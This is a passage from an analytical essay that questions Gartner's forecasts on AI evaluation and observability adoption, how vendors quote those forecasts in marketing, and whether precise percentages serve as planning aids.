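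Vendors then use the results to sell their products. Splunk's *Gartner Market Guide for AI Evaluation and Observability Platforms* offers a Gartner report free and advertises its prediction that 60% of engineering teams will use such platforms by 2028. HoneyHive, a start-up, appears in the same report. Its chief executive, Sharma, quotes the prediction in *HoneyHive Recognized in the 2026 Gartner Market Guide* and tells readers that teams investing now will be able to ship reliable AI when the market catches up.

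Vendors can also choose which number to show. Hyland's *2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Agentic AI* page opens with the 42% of organizations that plan to deploy agents within a year. Gartner's article on that hype cycle reports that 17% had already deployed them.

Splunk and HoneyHive carry Gartner's standard disclaimer at the bottom of their pages. In it, Gartner describes its publications as opinions and states that it endorses no vendor, does not advise buyers to choose only the highest-rated vendors, and does not warrant that the publications are fit for any purpose. Linden and Fenn's *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (2003) already disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. The disclaimer rightly presents forecasts as opinions, but a manager who sees "60% by 2028" in a vendor's slides may never read it.

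None of this shows that anyone at Gartner raised the 50% to please a client. Sellers account for slightly under a quarter of Gartner's contract value, and buyers have no use for an inflated forecast. Gartner also publishes predictions unfavorable to AI vendors, such as the one on abandoned projects, which underestimated how many would be abandoned. But Gartner can use bad news to sell advice too. Its page on why projects fail recommends observability systems and invites readers to talk to Gartner.

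The more realistic worry is that Gartner loses little from a wrong forecast if nobody checks it, while a precise and striking forecast gets into headlines and sales presentations. Managers may also help make the forecast true by buying observability because they have read that half of their competitors soon will. Someone checking the forecast in 2028 could not separate those purchases from the ones that would have happened anyway.

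### The case for forecasts as planning aids

Gartner's defenders can argue that the forecast should be judged by its usefulness to clients rather than its accuracy. Gartner presents its hype cycles as a way for clients to learn about a technology's promise for their own industry. Linden and Fenn likewise offered them in 2003 as help with decisions about timing. On this view, the March forecast is useful if it prompts a manager to ask which of the company's AI applications are being monitored.

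*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies* reports a related suggestion from Rowe and Wright that the consensus people reach while producing a forecast may be worth more than the forecast itself. That may be true for Gartner's analysts and for clients who discuss the question with them. It doesn't help readers of the press release, who get only the finished number.

A forecast meant only to prompt planning would not need the 15% and 50% figures. "Many more companies will observe their LLM applications" would prompt the same discussion, though it would attract less attention. Readers will put Gartner's percentages and target year into business cases, so it is fair to check them.

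The bank can treat the forecast as a reason to consider observability and ignore the percentages. Its need to observe the loan assistant depends on its legal duties, how often the assistant is wrong and how much a wrongful refusal would harm the applicant. Those factors would be the same whether 35% or 65% of deployments had observability in 2028.
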